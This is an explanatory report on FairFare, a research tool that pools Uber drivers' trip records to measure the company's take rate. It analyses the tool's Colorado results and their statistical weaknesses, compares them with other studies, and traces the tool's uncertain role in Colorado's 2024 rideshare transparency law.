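# FairFare: a tool for pooling rideshare drivers' trip data

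## What is FairFare, and how does it collect drivers' data?

FairFare is a web application that lets Uber drivers in the United States pool their trip records so that labor organizers at drivers' unions and similar groups can see the company's take rate. The take rate is the percentage of the rider's payment, excluding tips, that Uber keeps. Researchers at the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a group at Princeton University and Penn State University, built the tool from 2023 onward with Colorado Independent Drivers United, a union that helped design it and recruited its first drivers. The project is a crowdsourced audit, in which outsiders investigate an algorithm using records volunteered by the people subject to it.

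### The information gap

Uber and Lyft are rideshare platforms, companies that set fares and driver pay through an app. US statutes call them transportation network companies. The platform records what the rider paid, what the driver received, and where and when the car went for every trip, but the driver sees only part of this. According to *FairFare* (Calacci, Rao and colleagues, 2025), Uber drivers could find weekly summaries that included rider prices, but only through a payroll account on a desktop computer. Many drivers did not know about it, some had no access, and the summaries did not show prices for individual rides. Drivers could instead ask passengers what they had paid, but passengers sometimes complained, and a complaint could lead to deactivation, in which the platform removes a driver's access to the app, in effect dismissing them.

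Uber's move to upfront pricing made a driver's own pay harder to check as well. Drivers had earned fixed rates per mile and per minute, so anyone who knew the length of a trip could roughly work out the pay. Under upfront pricing, an algorithm sets the driver's pay for each trip. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) reported that Uber had introduced the system in 24 US cities by March of that year. Uber told the outlet that the algorithm used base fares, estimated distance and duration, demand at the destination and surge (a temporary rise in rider prices when demand is high), but did not answer when asked whether the list was complete. The change did benefit drivers by letting them see the fare and destination before accepting a trip.

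Sam Vance, who drove full-time in Columbus, Ohio, sent The Markup screenshots of two trips. On the first, of 20.9 miles, the rider paid about $30, of which Vance received $14.55 and Uber $13.49, with the rest going to sales tax. On the second, the rider paid $22, Vance received $6 and Uber $9. Uber had long put its average share at about 25 percent, but it kept more than 40 percent of both fares. A company spokesperson replied that the trips were not necessarily representative. That may well have been true, since two trips cannot establish an average, and Vance could provide only his own records.

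Organizers in Colorado faced the same difficulty on a larger scale. They had stories and screenshots, which platforms tend to dismiss as cherry-picked. When a rideshare transparency bill failed in the state's 2023 session, some organizers concluded that legislators had found the platforms' lobbyists more authoritative because they could cite internal data. According to *Unpacking Uber and Lyft's Predatory Take Rates*, a 2025 analysis by the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, only Uber and Lyft have pay data for all of their drivers, and they have consistently refused to disclose it. In *Call for Transparency in Rideshare Platform Operations*, Rao, Dalal and colleagues list pay, ride offers, promotions, suggested routes and the evaluation of drivers among the matters that platforms decide by opaque automated means.

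### Earlier attempts to pool worker data

FairFare followed other efforts to collect gig workers' data. The Shipt Calculator, which Calacci and Alex Pentland described in 2022, served couriers for the delivery company Shipt. It used text recognition to read pay details from screenshots so that workers didn't have to type them in, but each worker still had to gather the screenshots, as Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2025) point out in *FareShare*. Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' group in California, pooled data on 12,000 rides from 55 drivers for a pay study and calculated that they earned $6.20 an hour after expenses. This was far below what drivers had been led to expect from Proposition 22, the state's 2020 ballot measure on app-based work. In London, Worker Info Exchange tried to collect drivers' data on their behalf, using the European right to demand a copy of one's personal data. Platforms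 did not comply with its requests, and the drivers had little legal recourse.

Commercial apps such as Gridwise helped individual drivers track their own earnings but offered no easy way to combine the results. Calacci and colleagues write that no existing tool had the sole purpose of helping rideshare organizers collect and analyze pooled data. Pooling was not new, as the California study shows, but FairFare made it possible to collect a driver's whole trip history from a single login, without screenshots. It also collected what the rider paid for each trip, which is needed to calculate a take rate but not to study hourly earnings.

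### The team and the publication

Dana Calacci of Penn State, Varun Nagaraj Rao of Princeton and Samantha Dalal, then at the University of Colorado Boulder, are equal first authors of the FairFare paper. Andrés Monroy-Hernández, a computer scientist at Princeton, was the principal investigator. The other authors include Catherine Di and Kok-Wei Pua of Princeton, Danny Spitzberg of UC Berkeley, and Andrew Schwartz, who worked at Cornflower Labs. Mozilla Foundation's *Giving Gig Workers the Transparency They Deserve* traces the Observatory (WAO) to earlier work by Calacci and Spitzberg on tools for gig workers to investigate their own conditions. Dalal joined them, and the group built Gigbox, an open-source app for pooling data from several platforms. WAO says it is a nonprofit initiative that launched in 2022 and received money from the Mozilla Tech Fund as part of the fund's 2023 "Auditing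 AI" cohort.

The researchers say they were not neutral outsiders. One author worked part-time as an organizer for the partner union, and another drove part-time for Uber. In an interview for *Revolutionizing Rideshare*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Monroy-Hernández said that the Observatory puts support for worker organizations ahead of traditional academic research. Calacci and colleagues acknowledge that their sympathies probably affected how they collected and analyzed the data, and that organizers who hoped to keep working with them had a reason to hold back criticism.

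The paper first appeared as a preprint in February 2025. *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction* published it online on October 15, 2025, and the version of record, Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2026), *FairFare*, is article 7 in the issue dated February 25, 2026. The paper does not name the partner union, but Schwarz (2025), in the Princeton news article *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency*, identifies it as Colorado Independent Drivers United.

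### How the union and the researchers chose what to measure

The collaboration began in June 2023, when a researcher with long-standing ties to the union contacted it. The team had just won a grant to support community-led audits and needed a partner. The union was preparing for the 2024 legislative session, when it hoped to introduce two bills on opacity and manipulative design in rideshare and delivery apps.

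In online meetings that summer, union members often raised concerns about fairness, particularly in bonus offers. They suspected platforms of advertising bonuses and then preventing drivers from meeting the conditions. Testing this would have required drivers to screenshot each offer before it expired, usually within 15 to 30 seconds and often while driving, which was too much work and too dangerous.

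In late July an organizer suggested measuring the take rate. Passengers had been telling drivers what they paid, which was well above what the drivers received. Several members recalled calming passengers who were angry about an exorbitant price by showing them the driver's pay for the ride. The take rate needs only two main figures per trip, the rider's price and the driver's pay, so the group could realistically measure it. It is also much narrower than fairness, since it describes how a fare is divided and leaves out unpaid waiting time, the cost of running a car and how a platform assigns trips.

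The researchers first planned to get those two figures by putting a flyer with a QR code in each car. Passengers would scan it and enter what they had paid, drivers would enter what the platform had offered them, and the team would match the entries by the car's code and the time of submission. The plan was technically workable, but drivers objected as soon as they heard it. A passenger might complain about a driver who brought up pay, or the platform might treat the flyer as third-party advertising, which its terms of service forbid. Drivers could lose their accounts in either case. The researchers had not known about these risks, and they dropped the plan.

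A team member then came across Argyle, a commercial service that retrieves a person's work and pay records once that person has logged in and consented. It usually serves businesses such as mortgage lenders and background-check firms that need to verify income or employment. Argyle's data included what the rider had paid. To check this, one author ordered several rides from another author who drove for Uber, and they compared Argyle's figures with what each had seen in the Uber app. The figures matched. This small test showed that Argyle copied Uber's figures accurately on those trips, but not whether Uber's own records were right. In its *Consumer Terms* (2023), Argyle disclaims any ability to check that.

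The team proposed Argyle to the union in August 2023 and began designing the interface in September, while the union regularly commented on content and wording. Over the rest of the year, the union brought the researchers to meetings of a wider labor coalition, where three more unions asked to use the tool. Those three had no particular bill in mind and wanted any independent pay data.

### From a driver's login to an organizer's slide deck

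Organizers asked for a tool that would collect both driver pay and rider prices, require very little effort from drivers, provide aggregate data, and produce charts suitable for lawmakers and the public. They expected drivers to benefit mainly from pooling their data for a political purpose, and much less from advice on which trips to take. The team built FairFare for the web so that drivers wouldn't have to install anything.

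A driver can start by choosing an affiliation, such as a union, from a list or typing in a new one. The driver then completes a consent form for sharing data with the researchers and links an Uber account by logging in through Argyle. In a later deployment with a Washington State union, Rao and colleagues found that signing up took two to three minutes when nothing went wrong, and that trip records arrived two to 24 hours later, depending on how many there were. Of the 178 accounts that drivers connected in that deployment, 35 failed to deliver data. Most of these were Uber accounts, and the failures were usually caused by errors at Argyle that the team could not fix.

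Once the link works, Argyle retrieves the driver's entire history and refreshes it daily without further effort from the driver. According to Argyle's documentation, *Gigs*, each entry may contain the total charge to the customer, the platform's fees, and the driver's pay, tips and bonuses. It may also contain the times of request, acceptance, pickup and drop-off, the distance, the start and end coordinates, and a marker for surge. In November 2023, after FairFare had begun collecting data, Argyle added a separate field for the customer's price without fees and tips (*API enhancements*, 2023), which it fills only if the platform returns that figure directly.

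The price each rider paid was probably in drivers' accounts all along, in a form that few drivers could find and none could easily collect in bulk. The FairFare paper describes per-ride prices as unavailable to drivers. But under its consumer terms, Argyle can fetch only what users could reach by hand with their own login, and Vance's screenshots from 2022 show that Uber displayed the rider's payment for single trips to at least some drivers.

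When enough data has come in, FairFare texts the driver a link to a short survey. It asks what the driver thinks Uber's average take rate is, what a fair rate would be and which factors affect the take rate most. The union wanted to compare drivers' expectations with the actual figures, so drivers see their own results only after answering. The results show the average, highest and lowest take rates across the driver's past trips. Each driver can answer only once.

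The researchers use a script to export the records from the database, join them to the survey answers and affiliations, and calculate a take rate for each trip by dividing the platform's fees by the rider's price without tips. The script discards food deliveries, canceled rides, entries with missing values and trips with a negative take rate, which can occur when a rider's discount leaves Uber with a loss. The team then prepared slide decks for organizers, with a short explanation beside each chart for readers with no technical background. The first deck used data up to October 2023 and compared surge trips with ordinary trips, and airport trips with other trips. FairFare also had a live dashboard, but only the researchers could open it during the Colorado deployment. Organizers could request particular charts but could not explore the data themselves.

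The partner union recruited 45 drivers through its email list, its WhatsApp group and conversations at the local airport. Many more signed up from other states after a nonprofit media organization ran a publicity campaign. The organization was probably More Perfect Union, which named Ridehail Drivers United as a second group gathering data for the tool. Schwarz reported that by December 2025 FairFare had collected data on four million rides from over a thousand accounts. It is unclear whether the project is still active. Civic Tech Field Guide's *FairFare* (2025), a directory entry last modified in July 2026, marks it as "put to rest", but WAO lists it among its tools.

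### Why only Uber

FairFare calculates take rates only for Uber because, when the team built the tool, the Lyft records that came through Argyle did not include rider prices. Many drivers work for both companies, so the take rates cover only part of their work. Lyft records are still usable when only a driver's earnings matter, as in FareShare, a later extension of FairFare that estimates the lost wages of deactivated drivers. Calacci and colleagues also see a strategic problem with covering only one company. A company that is under scrutiny while its competitor is not may cut off access to the data or lobby for a law that forces every platform to disclose.

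### Privacy, and the risks that remain

Trip records reveal where and when a person works, and a platform that recognized a participating driver could retaliate. The team therefore stores names, contact details and account identifiers separately from trips and earnings, in a table with restricted access. Row-level security, a database rule that checks a user's identity before releasing each row, lets drivers read only their own records. Wider access requires an administrator key, which the researchers do not share outside the team. Drivers can request complete deletion of their data through a form on the site. A researcher initially handled these requests by hand, but an automated system now deletes the data immediately.

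Separating names from trips does not make the trips anonymous. The authors warn that patterns in the data could identify individual drivers, and Uber could do this especially easily because it has records of the same trips with the names attached. If the trip table leaked, Uber could probably match trips to drivers using only a few times and coordinates.

Argyle adds risks of its own. Drivers give their Uber login to a company most of them have never heard of, along with a limited power of attorney to act in their account. FairFare never receives the password. Argyle's terms say it has no relationship with the platforms it retrieves data from. The FairFare team takes some comfort in this because it means Argyle has no contractual duty to tell Uber who has signed up, though that is weaker than a promise not to. Users also warrant to Argyle that they are breaking no agreement with anyone else,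 which makes them responsible for any conflict with a platform's rules. If a driver disconnects the account at Argyle, FairFare stops receiving new records but keeps the ones it has already stored unless the driver separately asks for them to be erased.

The researchers' two main concerns are that Argyle might resell access to participants' data and that a platform might learn who took part. Under Argyle's *Privacy Notice*, the company may share identifiable records only in listed cases, such as sending them to recipients the user has chosen, but it may pass aggregated or de-identified information to third parties. A platform could use a subpoena or court order to find out who contributed, and no database design can rule that out. Uber can also notice the login itself. Rao and colleagues found that in Washington, Uber's security system sometimes emailed drivers about a sign-in from the wrong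 place, in one case Chicago instead of Seattle. These warnings do not show that Uber knew where the data was going, but they alarmed drivers who feared losing their accounts, and union staff had to reassure them. The FairFare team plans to develop its own collection method so that it no longer needs Argyle.

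## What did the data show, and how reliable are the figures?

Uber kept an average of 30 percent of the fare on the Colorado trips in FairFare's records. Schwarz reported that the drivers and their union had expected more. Uber kept about 10 percent of some fares and 80 percent of a few others. The average comes from 76,625 rides by 45 drivers. Calacci and colleagues gathered the records over 18 months, but each login brought in a driver's whole history, so the trips date from January 2017 to 2024.

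### The Colorado results

The researchers used this formula for every trip:

take rate = platform fees / (rider price − tips) × 100

The platform fees are those that Uber charges the driver, as they appear in the records from Argyle. Bonuses, tolls, taxes and reimbursements do not count as fees. The preprint has these averages for Colorado:

| Rides | Drivers | Number of rides | Rider price | Platform fees | Base pay | Tips | Average take rate |
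|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45 | 76,625 | $24.71 | $7.44 | $13.60 | $2.82 | 30% |
| Surge | 37 | 9,756 | $30.64 | $10.38 | $13.80 | $3.36 | 31% |
| Airport | 34 | 9,461 | $58.74 | $17.31 | $30.12 | $7.54 | 29% |

Outside Colorado, 440 drivers contributed 758,409 rides with an average take rate of 28 percent. Their trips averaged 7.5 miles, compared with 11.4 in Colorado.

The 30 percent figure covers almost eight years, and the take rate changed a lot over that period. In Colorado it peaked at about 44 percent around 2021–22, fell to about 24 percent in 2024 and then began to rise again. The rate in other states followed a similar pattern, usually a little below Colorado's until the two converged in 2024.

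Uber's pricing changed over the same years. Ocampo (2025) traces the company's commission from 10 percent in some early promotions to 25 percent in 2014 in *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'*, a National Employment Law Project fact sheet. In 2021, Uber's *Upcoming changes to the driver app* still listed a fee of 25 percent for standard rides in California and 28 percent for larger or premium cars. Upfront pricing replaced fixed commissions in many US cities in 2022. Uber does not publish the date of the change for each area, so the researchers could not measure its effect by comparing take rates before and after it. The fall in the take rate after 2022 is surprising because other studies found the opposite.

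In FairFare's survey, drivers estimated on average that Uber kept 55 percent of their fares. The actual figure was 33 percent, which was still more than the 21 percent they considered fair. Drivers outside Colorado also overestimated the share taken from their fares, but the actual share was close to what they considered fair.

The preprint does not explain why the survey comparison uses 33 percent when the average across rides is 30 percent. The reason may be that the survey comparison counts each driver once, while the average across rides gives more weight to drivers with more trips. Some of the overestimate may also arise because drivers who compare the passenger's price with their own pay will probably count taxes and insurance as Uber's share, while FairFare counts only the fees.

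### Surge and airport rides

The researchers compared types of ride by their most common take rate, or mode. It was 38.9 percent for surge rides and 28.5 percent for airport rides, compared with 27.2 percent for both non-surge and non-airport rides. They concluded that Uber takes a larger share of the fare on surge and airport trips, so drivers miss part of the benefit of work they generally prefer.

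The averages give much weaker support. The average take rate was only one point higher for surge rides than for all rides, and one point lower for airport rides. A mode depends only on where rides cluster most densely, so it can differ greatly between two groups whose averages are nearly the same. Both comparisons were statistically significant, but with more than 9,000 rides in each group, even a very small difference can be significant. Rides by the same driver are also not independent, which makes ordinary tests too likely to find a significant difference.

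For surge rides, the dollar amounts are stronger evidence than the percentages. The average surge ride cost the passenger $5.93 more than the average ride overall, while Uber's fees were $2.94 higher and the driver's base pay was 20 cents higher. Drivers may have gained more, because base pay excludes bonuses and Uber may have recorded some surge payments as bonuses. Still, about half the extra money went to Uber. The claim about airport rides is based on a 1.3-point difference between modes, but the averages differ in the opposite direction.

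### Why 30 percent can also be 34 percent

The table's averages don't produce the 30 percent figure if the rider price includes the tip. The formula subtracts tips, so the price of $24.71 minus the $2.82 tip leaves $21.89, and fees of $7.44 are 34 percent of that. Dividing the fees by the full price gives 30 percent.

The $24.71 price probably includes tips. Base pay, tips and fees add up to $23.86, which leaves 85 cents for taxes, tolls and other items. If passengers had paid tips on top of the price, those items would have to account for $3.67.

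The team more likely calculated a percentage for each ride and averaged the percentages than forgot to subtract tips. Averaging this way can give a different answer from dividing average fees by average prices. Forgetting to subtract tips would not explain the published surge figure of 31 percent, because average surge fees are 34 percent of the full price and 38 percent of the price without tips.

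If Uber keeps $1 of a $10 fare and $25 of a $50 fare, its take rates are 10 and 50 percent, which average 30 percent per ride. But it has kept $26 of the $60 total, or 43 percent. The per-ride average gives a cheap trip as much weight as an expensive one. On this reading, FairFare's 30 percent is the average across rides, and 34 percent is Uber's share of all the money passengers paid, excluding tips. The 34 percent figure is more informative about drivers' total income.

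Another inconsistency, which is harder to resolve, is in an appendix comparing Colorado with other states. It puts the average customer charge at $17.99 for the same 45 drivers and 76,625 rides, but base pay and fees alone come to $21.05, so $17.99 cannot be the average price of those rides. The figures for other states have the same problem, with a charge of $16.01 against $18.71 in base pay and fees, so the error seems to lie in how the researchers produced the whole column. It does not necessarily affect the take rates, which they calculated ride by ride, but the appendix's prices cannot be used to check those rates.

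### Few drivers, many rides

The 45 drivers contributed an average of about 1,700 rides each. One driver's rides tend to resemble each other because drivers usually work similar hours in similar places with the same car. The 76,625 rides from 45 people are therefore much less informative than the same number drawn at random from across the state. A few full-time drivers could account for much of the total, but the preprint does not show how the rides were distributed among drivers. It also gives no margin of error for the 30 percent figure.

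The drivers were also volunteers from among the union's contacts, and people who already suspected Uber of taking too much had more reason to join. Uber sets the take rate, so this doesn't necessarily bias it upward, but drivers influence their own average through the hours they work and the offers they accept. The records from 2017 and the following years also miss drivers who had already quit, because only people who still had a usable account when FairFare began collecting could contribute.

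The drivers outside Colorado came from many places, and their average was within two percentage points of Colorado's. This makes it less likely that the 30 percent figure is peculiar to one union's contacts, although the other drivers were volunteers too.

While cleaning the data, the team removed every ride with a negative take rate, which pushed the average up. If 95 rides out of 100 had a take rate of 32 percent and the other five had one of minus 20 percent, the average would be 29.4 percent, and removing the five would raise it to 32 percent. The preprint does not report how many rides the team dropped for this reason, so the size of the effect is unknown. Uber's *How can pricing serve riders and drivers?* confirms that the company does not charge a service fee on every trip, so trips that earn it nothing are part of its normal business.

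The wide range of take rates is more certain than the average, because even an unrepresentative sample can show that some rides had a take rate of 80 percent. Dalal told Schwarz that drivers struggle to establish a stable routine when they cannot predict how much the platform will take. Rostain writes in *The untapped potential of rideshare take rate disclosure requirements* that Uber pointed to this variation in its lawsuit over Colorado's disclosure law, arguing that a high fee on one ride may not represent the company's average. That is correct, but Rostain replies that passengers will also see rides with small fees.

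### The higher figures that came first

The first take rates made public were much higher than those in the preprint. In *How Uber Robs Its Drivers*, a More Perfect Union video, Dalal told Escalona in an interview that the most common take rate in FairFare's preliminary results was about 53 percent for surge rides and 46 percent for others. The preprint's figures for the same groups are 39 and 27 percent.

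Both sets of figures are modes, so the choice of average does not account for the drop, and the preprint does not explain it. Dalal described the early results as preliminary, but the video's summary presented 53 percent as the most that Uber was taking, when it was the most common rate for surge rides. The later figures come from a larger set of rides and should replace the earlier ones. Because the results changed so much during the project, the final modes should also be treated with caution.

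### A larger study in Britain

In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers between 2016 and 2024. Worker Info Exchange obtained the records through data requests on the drivers' behalf, and Uber's files included passenger fares. The files had no common trip number, so the researchers matched fares to driver payments by timestamp. Because of a change in Uber's records, they had no usable fares for the year starting in February 2022.

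Uber had charged British drivers a fixed 20 percent of the fare, and later 25 percent. In 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, which is similar to upfront pricing in the United States. Its mean take rate afterward was still 25 percent, which supports Uber's claim that its share had remained stable. But the median rose to 29 percent, and only 46 percent of drivers still averaged at least 75 percent of the fare.

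Binns and colleagues kept the trips on which Uber lost money, which helped to hold the mean below the median. If they had removed those trips, as FairFare's rule requires, their mean would have been higher than 25 percent. Comparing Britain's 25 percent directly with Colorado's 30 percent therefore exaggerates the difference, though nobody can say by how much.

The study also found that Uber took its largest percentages from the most expensive trips. As a result, the amount Uber kept after paying the driver rose 38 percent, from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour of trip time, while its mean take rate stayed the same. An average that counts every trip equally cannot show this increase. A similar pattern in Colorado would explain why Uber's share of the money there appears to be higher than its average share of a ride.

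The British sample is larger than Colorado's but has some of the same weaknesses. It covers 258 volunteers out of roughly 100,000 drivers, and drivers with grievances may have been more likely to sign up. The researchers also caution that they could not separate the effects of dynamic pricing from other changes, such as shifts in passenger demand or the number of drivers.

### Sherman's rising take rates

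Len Sherman, an adjunct professor at Columbia Business School, has published much higher figures for the United States. In a 2025 analysis that Ocampo cites, he estimated that Uber's take rate rose from roughly 32 percent when upfront pricing began to 42 percent in late 2024. Over roughly the same period, FairFare's rate for Colorado fell from its peak to about 24 percent.

In 2026 Sherman examined nine years of records from three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, who together had completed about 50,000 trips. According to The Rideshare Guy, a newsletter for drivers, he found that the gap between what passengers paid and what drivers earned began to widen in 2019 and grew sharply in 2022. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, reported his conclusion that the average take rate had passed 50 percent in many US cities. For one Texas driver, it had risen from 15 percent in Uber's early years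 to more than 50 percent.

Three long histories can show how pay changed for three people, but not the average across many cities, however many trips they contain. FairFare's sample of 45 drivers is broader, and its sample of 440 drivers in other states is much broader still. But the number of drivers may not be the main reason the results disagree. Sherman looked at the gap between what passengers paid and what drivers earned, while FairFare uses the fees in Uber's records, which could leave out charges that are neither driver pay nor part of the recorded fee. If those charges grew after 2022, FairFare's take rate could fall while Sherman's rose. No published study has tested this explanation.

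Drivers Union calculated in *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025) that the amount Uber kept per trip in Seattle rose from $4.69 in 2019 to $13.06 in 2024. These figures are consistent with a growing gap, but they do not by themselves establish a higher take rate, since Uber's percentage would rise only if the amount it kept grew faster than fares.

### Uber's own figure and the question of insurance

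Uber puts its share at about half of Sherman's 2025 estimate. In reply to a Consumer Reports investigation, Uber said its US take rate was around 20 percent after adjusting for insurance and had been for years. The Rideshare Guy reported that Uber, responding to Sherman's 2026 study, told reporters it had kept an average of 21 percent of each fare in the third quarter of 2025.

Uber also objected to how Consumer Reports measured the take rate. The investigators put volunteer riders and drivers in the same room, which Uber argued distorted the results because a driver's pay depends partly on the distance to the pickup. That criticism does not apply to FairFare, whose records come from ordinary trips.

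Insurance is the larger point of dispute. State laws require commercial coverage while a passenger is in the car, and Uber lists this cost separately from its service fee in the weekly breakdown it shows drivers. Uber's *Service Fee, explained* also separates taxes, government fees and other expenses from the service fee. It starts from the passenger's price before promotions, so the listed price can be higher than what the passenger paid after a discount.

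Ocampo gives an example of how much this matters. On one weekly statement, Uber put its own share at 17 percent and the driver's at 45 percent, with the remaining 38 percent going to taxes and operating expenses. The same week supports at least three take rates:

- Uber's share is 17 percent if the other costs belong to neither side.
- It is 27 percent if one sets the other costs aside and considers only the money divided between Uber and the driver.
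- It is 55 percent if everything the driver did not receive counts as Uber's.

Ocampo defends the 55 percent figure, arguing that Uber should not deduct its operating costs when drivers must pay for gas, repairs and their own insurance out of their share. This is a reasonable objection to the 17 percent figure. But the 55 percent also includes taxes that Uber passes on to governments, and it makes little sense to count those as money the company keeps. Insurance is harder to classify because Uber does pay for it, but drivers cannot see whether the charge for a given trip matches the cost.

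Sherman reviewed 120 rides booked through Uber Reserve over two years and found that the charge for insurance and operations varied between nearly identical trips, according to Benzinga's *Uber's Insurance Charges Varied by Ride Despite the Same Route and Driver*. This gives some reason to doubt a take rate that excludes the charge, because the rate depends on how Uber chooses to allocate its costs.

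FairFare's figure of 24 percent for 2024 is close to Uber's and far from Sherman's. Excluding insurance from the fees in the Argyle records would explain this, but it is unclear from the preprint whether they exclude it. Uber could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing consistent figures for all its drivers, but Ocampo notes that it stopped including its global take rate in its quarterly results in 2025. Colorado may eventually provide a better check. Princeton CITP's *Building on Colorado’s Success* explains that the state's 2024 law also requires rideshare platforms to send it data twice a year.

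## Did FairFare help to pass Colorado's transparency law?

FairFare probably helped Colorado Independent Drivers United prepare for negotiations over the state's 2024 law, but there is little evidence that it changed the law's wording or was the reason it passed. Legislators had considered a similar bill in 2023, before the FairFare project began. The later bill also required less of the companies, which may have mattered more than any new data.

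### The bill that failed in 2023

State Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced *Senate Bill 23-098* in the Colorado General Assembly in January 2023. It would have made rideshare and delivery companies show both the driver and the customer the price, the driver's pay and the take rate for every job. It defined the take rate more broadly than FairFare does, including money the company used for taxes and operating costs. Before accepting a trip, drivers would have seen the estimated fare and what the company had already offered other drivers for the same trip. Deactivated drivers could have appealed to the state, which could have ordered the company to reinstate them.

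The Senate Finance Committee killed the bill on May 2, 2023, by five votes to two. Some organizers blamed the defeat on lobbyists' use of internal company data, and the dispute over the bill's cost gives that view some support. The state based its cost estimate on 62,113 app-based drivers in Colorado. The Common Sense Institute, a think tank, used data from four companies to argue in its *Fiscal Impact Analysis of Colorado 2023 Senate Bill 098* that there were at least 248,378. It put the cost at $2.8 million to $4 million, up to 5.6 times the official estimate. A union without access to the companies' records would have had trouble checking the driver count.

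However, take rates would not have settled the argument about cost or most of the other objections in TSS Colorado's *Gig-worker transparency bill runs out of gas* (2023). Uber said it could not break down a price in advance without knowing whether drivers would accept the trip. DoorDash thought it unfair to treat drivers who refused every job the same as those who worked hard. The president of the regional NAACP warned that drivers who could see destinations might avoid poorer neighborhoods with more Black residents. The labor department had also threatened to seek a veto if the bill drew on a fund the department wanted to protect.

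The bill's supporters already had their own estimate of the platforms' take rate. Sophie Mariam, an analyst at the Colorado Fiscal Institute, wrote in The Colorado Sun that platforms could keep 50 to 70 percent of a rider's fare. Her colleagues had collected the figures by noting what they paid for rides and asking the drivers how much they received. FairFare later gave the union far more records, but these showed an average take rate of about 30 percent, which made the platforms look less greedy than the earlier estimate had.

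### What the 2024 law requires

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-075* (2024) on June 5, 2024, and its rules on fares and trip offers took effect on February 1, 2025. Before a driver accepts a trip, the platform must show the pay, the distance and direction to the destination, and any tip the rider has already entered. It must also estimate the total time and mileage, including the drive to the pickup.

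After the trip, the app must show the driver the rider's payment, the driver's pay and the tip on a single screen, and provide a copy that remains available for at least a year. It must show riders the fare and the driver's pay before it lets them tip. These figures must appear in larger type than anything else on the screen. Each month, drivers receive a summary of their pay, mileage and working time, including time spent waiting for rides.

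The rules on deactivation, which the law defines as a loss of access for 72 hours or more, took effect on June 1, 2025. Platforms must publish a policy that lists the possible grounds. They must give a deactivated driver written reasons within 24 hours, although their policies may make an exception for alleged assault or other serious misconduct. The driver has 30 days to challenge the decision, and the platform normally has 14 days to review it. A state-certified drivers' organization can represent the driver, and the platforms pay for it through a charge of up to seven cents a trip. The law also bars platforms from punishing drivers for turning down rides.

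The law does not use the term "take rate," limit the share a platform may keep, or set minimum pay. Calacci and colleagues point out that drivers can now calculate the platform's share from the two amounts on the screen. The result will usually be higher than FairFare's take rate because it includes taxes.

### How the wording changed

As introduced, Senate Bill 24-075 still required platforms to display the take rate, and it gave drivers at least 60 seconds to consider each offer. On February 20, 2024, a Senate committee replaced the whole text with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), which dropped both requirements and contained nearly the final wording on fares. Calacci and colleagues list more time to consider offers among the union's gains, but the signed law guarantees no minimum time.

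Dalal, of the FairFare team, testified on behalf of the union that day, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-075* (2024). Uber and Lyft sent representatives to oppose the bill. The sponsors handed out the amendment at the start of the hearing, so Dalal's testimony cannot have shaped it. FairFare's data could have had an influence earlier, because the researchers shared their first results with the union in October 2023.

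### The evidence that FairFare made a difference

The main evidence is a 45-minute Zoom interview in the summer of 2024 with two union officers, the executive vice president and the secretary-treasurer. They said the research gave them "a clearer picture of what to debate" and of what would appeal to lawmakers. Having their own pay data made them feel better prepared when they negotiated with the platforms. They particularly valued examples of rides on which Uber had kept 80 percent or more, because these supported drivers' accounts of unfair pay.

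The officers were well placed to judge how the data had helped them prepare, but less so to know what had persuaded legislators or led the companies to make concessions. The researchers' evaluation did not include any legislators or company representatives. Calacci and colleagues acknowledge that the union's close ties to the research team probably biased the officers' answers, which were largely uncritical. They also say they cannot trace any particular phrase in the law to their data.

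Even so, Calacci and colleagues write in the preprint's abstract that organizers reported FairFare had helped influence the bill's language and passage. In the journal abstract, they say only that it "helped influence state-level advocacy," which fits the evidence better. In an article written after the journal published the paper, Schwarz still credits examples of very high take rates with helping to make the case for the law. That is plausible, but Schwarz does not identify any legislator they persuaded.

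Changes to the bill since 2023 could explain why it passed, even without FairFare. The 2024 bill covered only rideshare platforms, while a separate bill dealt with delivery companies. It left the first review of a deactivation to the platform, whereas the 2023 bill would have let drivers take their cases straight to a state hearing. Industry leaders had refused to negotiate on that idea. The new bill was also cheaper, with $164,741 in funding for its first year, compared with an official estimate of about $700,000 for the 2023 bill. Senator Kevin Priola, who had voted against the earlier bill, sponsored the new one with Rodriguez.

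The campaign also included drivers' own stories. One driver told a Senate committee about receiving only about a third of a roughly $75 fare. FairFare's data could indicate whether such a ride was typical, but the union could have presented the story without that data.

### The Observatory's advice on applying the law

After the law passed, the Workers' Algorithm Observatory sent the state labor department comments on how to apply it. The group asked that drivers be able to download their trip records as a CSV file, which any spreadsheet program can open. This would have let drivers pool their fares and pay without taking screenshots or giving Argyle their login. The group also asked that riders be able to see the driver's pay in their ride history.

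The law requires platforms to send the state details of one trip in every thousand twice a year, including the rider's payment and the driver's pay. The Observatory also proposed dividing trips by area, time, type of vehicle and drivers' language and gender, then choosing one in a thousand at random from each group. That would have prevented platforms from choosing trips that made their pay look better, and would have made it easier to compare groups of drivers.

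The state does not appear to have required the downloads. The Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics' *Interpretive Notice & Formal Opinion (“INFO”) #23B*, last updated on November 14, 2025, allows platforms to provide the monthly summaries as a data file, by email, or on a page in the app. For individual trips, it requires only that the information stay accessible for a year. The division had not yet published a sampling method, but said it would give platforms more guidance before their first reports were due in August 2026.

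### Uber's lawsuit

Uber sued the governor and the head of the labor standards division in January 2025, about three weeks before the fare disclosures were to begin. In *Uber Technologies v. Moss*, the company argued that the law violated its First Amendment right to free speech by forcing it to deliver a political message. Its lawyer summed up the message as "You take too much money," according to the Denver Gazette's *Federal judge rejects Uber’s challenge, lets rideshare disclosure law take effect*. Uber also complained that the law prescribed the screen's design as well as its contents.

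US courts give governments some freedom to make businesses disclose facts about their services. Rostain explains that Uber claimed the fare disclosures went beyond this because they were misleading, controversial and too burdensome. Uber objected, among other things, that the driver's pay shown on the screen leaves out reimbursements for costs such as tolls, and that the company could explain expenses such as insurance only in smaller type.

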